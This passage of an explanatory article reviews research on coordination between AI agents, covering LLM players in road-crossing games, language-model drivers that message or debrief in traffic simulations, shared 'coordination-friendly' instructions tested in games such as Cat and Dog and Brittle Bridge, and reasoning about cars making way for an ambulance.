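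Without guidance, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a higher collision risk than people and were no more likely to cross first. Doubao crossed first more often than people but also had a higher risk. GPT had a lower risk than people but was too cautious. Telling the models to infer the other player's intentions before acting did not significantly reduce the risk, and telling them to put safety first made them all overcautious. The risks were estimated over two seconds against a partner who could not react, so they are not crash rates.

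By comparing good and bad human games, Yang and colleagues identified three features of successful encounters:

- **Predictability.** The outcome becomes clear early. They measured this by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, over the probabilities of the pedestrian crossing first, the car crossing first and a collision. It is 1.58 when all three are equally likely and 0.16 when one has a probability of 98 per cent and the others 1 per cent each.
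- **Complementary priorities.** One player claims the crossing and the other gives way. They expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle from 0° (purely selfish) to 90° (purely altruistic). In good encounters the two angles add up to about 90°. A lower sum means that both are racing, and a higher one that both are holding back.
- **Awareness of advantage.** The player who is closer or faster usually goes first. When neither had an advantage, the car was more likely to go first, which fits its smaller collision penalty.

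Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the models' instructions. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama then had a lower collision risk than people and were as likely as people to cross first. Doubao became more assertive without added risk, and GPT was less timid than under the other instructions.

Because the language models were too slow to play live, Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions and tested them with 24 new participants. With the three principles, the combined score of player and agent was nearly four times as high as with the basic instructions and 43 per cent higher than the score of two people playing together, but only 12 per cent higher than with the instruction to put safety first. The safety instruction therefore also beat human pairs, by about 28 per cent, and accounted for roughly 85 per cent of the improvement over the basic instructions.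 A collision lowers a pair's score by up to 400 points compared with a smooth crossing, so avoiding collisions affects the score far more than saving time does.

When the agents played one another, networks trained only to imitate the human games scored lower than the one with the three principles. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because its training games included no examples of players recovering from a bad start.

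Knowing which player had the advantage made little difference when an agent played against recorded people, but a large difference when it played its own copy. Two copies need some difference in their situations to take different roles, as do two identical driverless cars in a narrow street. A rule that the closer or faster one goes first assigns these roles unless the two are evenly placed.

The study did not compare groups with different customs, so it doesn't show that an agent could tell which group it had joined. The agents also learned that a car can be more assertive than a pedestrian because it has less to lose, a principle that would be wrong in a place where drivers always stop for pedestrians.

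### Exchanging messages

Agents with a radio link could agree on a convention when they meet. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model drivers in six simulated traffic scenes. In three, one vehicle could see a hazard that another could not. In the other three, the vehicles had to negotiate who would go first. Every half-second, each driver chose a command such as "slow down" and could also broadcast a message in English, which the others received at the next step.

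Cui and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to compare untrained drivers with drivers that learned from experience by one of two methods. In reflection, each driver reviewed its own failures and added the lessons to its instructions. In debriefing, the method that gives the paper its name, the drivers discussed a failure together, with one proposing a joint strategy and the others responding. The learning drivers could practise each scene up to 60 times. The table shows how often drivers reached their destination in time without a collision, averaged over three training runs.

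| Scene | Silent, untrained | Messages, untrained | Silent, reflection | Messages, reflection | Messages, debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, hidden hazard | 0% | 4% | 0% | 34% | 94% |
| Red light, hidden hazard | 7% | 39% | 6% | 48% | 93% |
| Left turn, hidden hazard | 7% | 14% | 23% | 48% | 92% |
| Overtaking, negotiation | 7% | 12% | 37% | 43% | 96% |
| Highway merge | 0% | 33% | 84% | 80% | 93% |
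| Highway exit | 66% | 47% | 67% | 46% | 81% |

Messages alone were not enough. Untrained drivers often left out what the other driver needed to know, and even when a message made sense, the recipient might choose a command that didn't fit it. After training, messages were most useful in the hidden-hazard scenes, where they supplied facts that drivers could not learn by practicing silently.

The benefit was less clear when the cars had to negotiate. Cui and colleagues conclude that drivers generally did better in silence in the two highway scenes. Drivers that had reflected on their own did better in silence at the exit, but the small difference in the merge could be chance. Untrained drivers merged better with messages but still failed two times in three.

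Debriefing gave the best results in every scene, but Cui and colleagues tested it only with drivers that could also send messages, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of talking on the road from that of agreeing on a strategy beforehand. In the highway merge, silent drivers that had reflected but had not agreed on a strategy succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Results also varied so much between training runs that the gap between 84 and 93 per cent may not be real.

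Drivers that debriefed together developed a short code, with words such as "hold" and "go", and shared strategies for using it. These strategies are conventions, much like those that agents learn in self-play, so the drivers are not strangers to each other. A test of zero-shot coordination would pair drivers from separate debriefing groups. Those drivers might use the same words but disagree about who should speak first.

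Delay is another obstacle. GPT-4o mini took about ten seconds to make each decision, in which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 140 metres. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to copy the debriefed drivers, which cut the average decision time to between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds, depending on the scene. The smaller model still succeeded 83 to 100 per cent of the time. But a proposal takes one half-second step to arrive and a reply takes another, so a driver can't know that the other has agreed until a second after making the proposal, when a car at 50 km/h would have travelled 14 metres. Drivers who make conflicting proposals at once need longer to agree.

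Messages also require a shared channel. Many earlier systems exchange data that only cars with the same kind of neural network can interpret. Cui and colleagues chose English partly to avoid this and partly because human drivers could understand it too. But a common language doesn't help if the other car has no compatible radio. A car whose message never arrives may also be more confident than it should be.

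Agents may also fail to mention the convention they need to agree on. Two cars could send each other the message "I'm pulling over for the ambulance" and then collide because neither specified a side. An agent that assumes its own convention is the natural one has little reason to state it. This may be why the two copies of Grok 3 in the maze experiment did not explain their coordinates at the start.

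### Agreeing on general principles

Developers who can't foresee every situation could still agree in advance on how their agents should choose. Hayler and colleagues call such an agreement a coordination-friendly definition. Each developer adds the same short, task-independent text to its agent's instructions. This serves the same purpose for language models as a shared training method, such as other-play, does for reinforcement-learning agents.

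The hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It has the agent check whether a different signalling code would work just as well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, "light on means cat" fails this test because the opposite code is equally good, but removing the wall passes.

Hayler and colleagues gave this definition to four models, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, and every pairing scored exactly 5 points in Cat and Dog. Without it, pairs of different models had averaged 2.9. When the researchers instead showed the models examples of good play from three other games, pairs of different models averaged 4.8, but pairs of copies of the same model fell from 4.5 to 2.8. Each pairing played five games, so either change could be due to chance. However, some pairs given the examples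 still lost points by guessing wrong, and no pair given the definition did.

The definition also offset the harm that extra reasoning had done to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, raising its average at high reasoning effort from 0.86 to 4.92. However, the definition did not improve scores in the small version of Hanabi.

Hayler and colleagues tested two models on all nine tasks, pairing each model with a copy of itself. Each cell in the table shows the result without the definition, followed by the result with it.

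| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | Grok 4.1 Fast: score | GPT-5.2: failures | GPT-5.2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.8 → 5.0 | 9% → 0% | 4.5 → 5.0 |
| Ten-round signalling | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Same, with hidden buttons | 8% → 4% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 14% → 2% | 77.0 → 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.4 → 8.2 | 10% → 18% | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| Tiny Hanabi, fixed | 21% → 3% | 7.8 → 7.8 | 20% → 13% | 7.9 → 7.2 |
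| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | −5.6 → −5.9 | 2% → 2% | −8.9 → −8.4 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 6.1 → 6.3 | 2% → 2% | 7.2 → 6.9 |

Failures fell in six tasks for Grok and five for GPT-5.2, but fewer failures did not always mean a better score. In ten-round signalling, the sender can reveal the correct lever every time for a safe total of 50 points, but the players can score much more by forming a code during play. If the guesser quits in the first round for 0.5 points, it then sees which lever was correct and can work out what the signal meant. If the sender keeps to the same code, the pair earns 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. The definition steered both models away from forming a code. It eliminated Grok's 4 per cent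 failure rate but reduced its score by almost half.

Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution preferable to a catastrophic mismatch, and point out that off-belief learning would have the same drawback. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. It worked best in Brittle Bridge, where Grok's failures doubled but its average rose by more than 130 points, because the players now failed by getting stuck waiting for each other to go first rather than by collapsing the bridge. A single collapse deducts 1,000 points, which would have lowered the average over 50 games by 20. The average with the definition was −15.9, so the bridge can't have collapsed even once.

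The definition had a weaker effect on code agents, which write a program in advance. In Cat and Dog, their average score with other models' programs rose from −0.51 to 4.46. In the game where one lever has a slightly higher reward and another has a big red arrow, they began to agree on the lever with the higher reward. In the other games, Hayler and colleagues found no reduction in the gap between self-play and cross-play. The definition changed the programs, but they rarely covered unusual cases.

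The definition made results worse in the fixed version of Tiny Hanabi, where the programs had done well by following alphabetical order. Gemini's and DeepSeek's programs now scored exactly 8 points with their own partners, the safe plan's score. Grok's and Claude's averaged 9.67, as they would if five out of six programs still used a code. The average score between models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, lower than if all had played safe or all had followed alphabetical order. A shared principle therefore becomes another source of mismatch unless it leads every agent to the same choice.

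Hayler and colleagues also had a program search for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to a list of principles, such as adding, removing or rewording one. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs to play Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a second model acting as a critic revised them to comply with each proposed list. The search scored each list by how well the revised programs played together in each game, and kept a new list unless another scored at least as well in both games and better in one. Showing GPT-5.4 examples of failed games did not help, because its proposals then became too specific to those games.

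The resulting definition is a single sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written one. Agents following it should prefer actions that make sense under several ways the partner might plausibly interpret them, and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved Grok's scores as a text agent by more than the hand-written version did, although the search had used only code agents. It also produced modest gains when programs from different models played together, but not when both programs came from the same model.

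### The emergency vehicle as a worked case

Nobody has compared these remedies in cars making way for an emergency vehicle, so the following is untested reasoning. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind two driverless cars from different manufacturers that are side by side on a road with two lanes in the same direction. One car learned to pull right and the other to pull left.

Looking up the law is the best remedy if the cars know where they are and the law names a side. In California, only the car that learned to pull left has to change. If its lookup is correct 95 per cent of the time and it otherwise keeps its old rule, the two cars choose different sides 5 per cent of the time. The car could load the rule when it enters the state, so a slow language model would not be a problem. In Germany, the car would also have to check its lane and the speed of the traffic. In India, the manufacturer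 would have to use recordings of how local drivers make way to add the custom.

If the location is unknown, or the law is silent, the cars can watch other drivers. The ambulance reaches the cars behind them first, so their rear cameras may show the local convention in use. What they can learn depends on which cars they see:

| Local rule | Car in the left lane | Car in the right lane |
|---|---|---|
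| Everyone pulls right | right | right |
| Everyone pulls left | left | left |
| Rescue corridor | left | right |

Suppose the three rules are equally likely at first and 99 per cent of drivers obey the local one. After a right-lane car pulls right, "everyone pulls right" and the corridor are equally likely, at just under 50 per cent each. If a left-lane car then pulls right as well, the probability that the rule is "everyone pulls right" rises to 99 per cent. Copying the cars behind also continues the path the ambulance is already using. But the first cars the ambulance reaches have nobody to copy, and if each waits for the other to move, they delay the ambulance.

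If there is no time to look anything up or watch anyone, the cars must rely on a principle their developers installed beforehand. Stopping, the usual safe fallback, is a bad choice here because two cars that stop side by side block the road. A better principle is to move towards the nearer edge. This rule stays the same if the road is mirrored, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice between left and right, and both other-play and the hand-written definition would allow it.

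On a road wide enough for three vehicles, this principle works even if only one manufacturer adopts it. The cars block such a road only if they steer towards each other, which can't happen if one moves towards its nearer edge. On a narrower road, both cars would stay in their lanes and the ambulance would be stuck. They should then keep moving, and the car slightly behind should drop back and pull in behind the other. This frees a lane sooner than if the car in front dropped back, so the cars don't need a convention to choose between the two plans unless they are exactly level.
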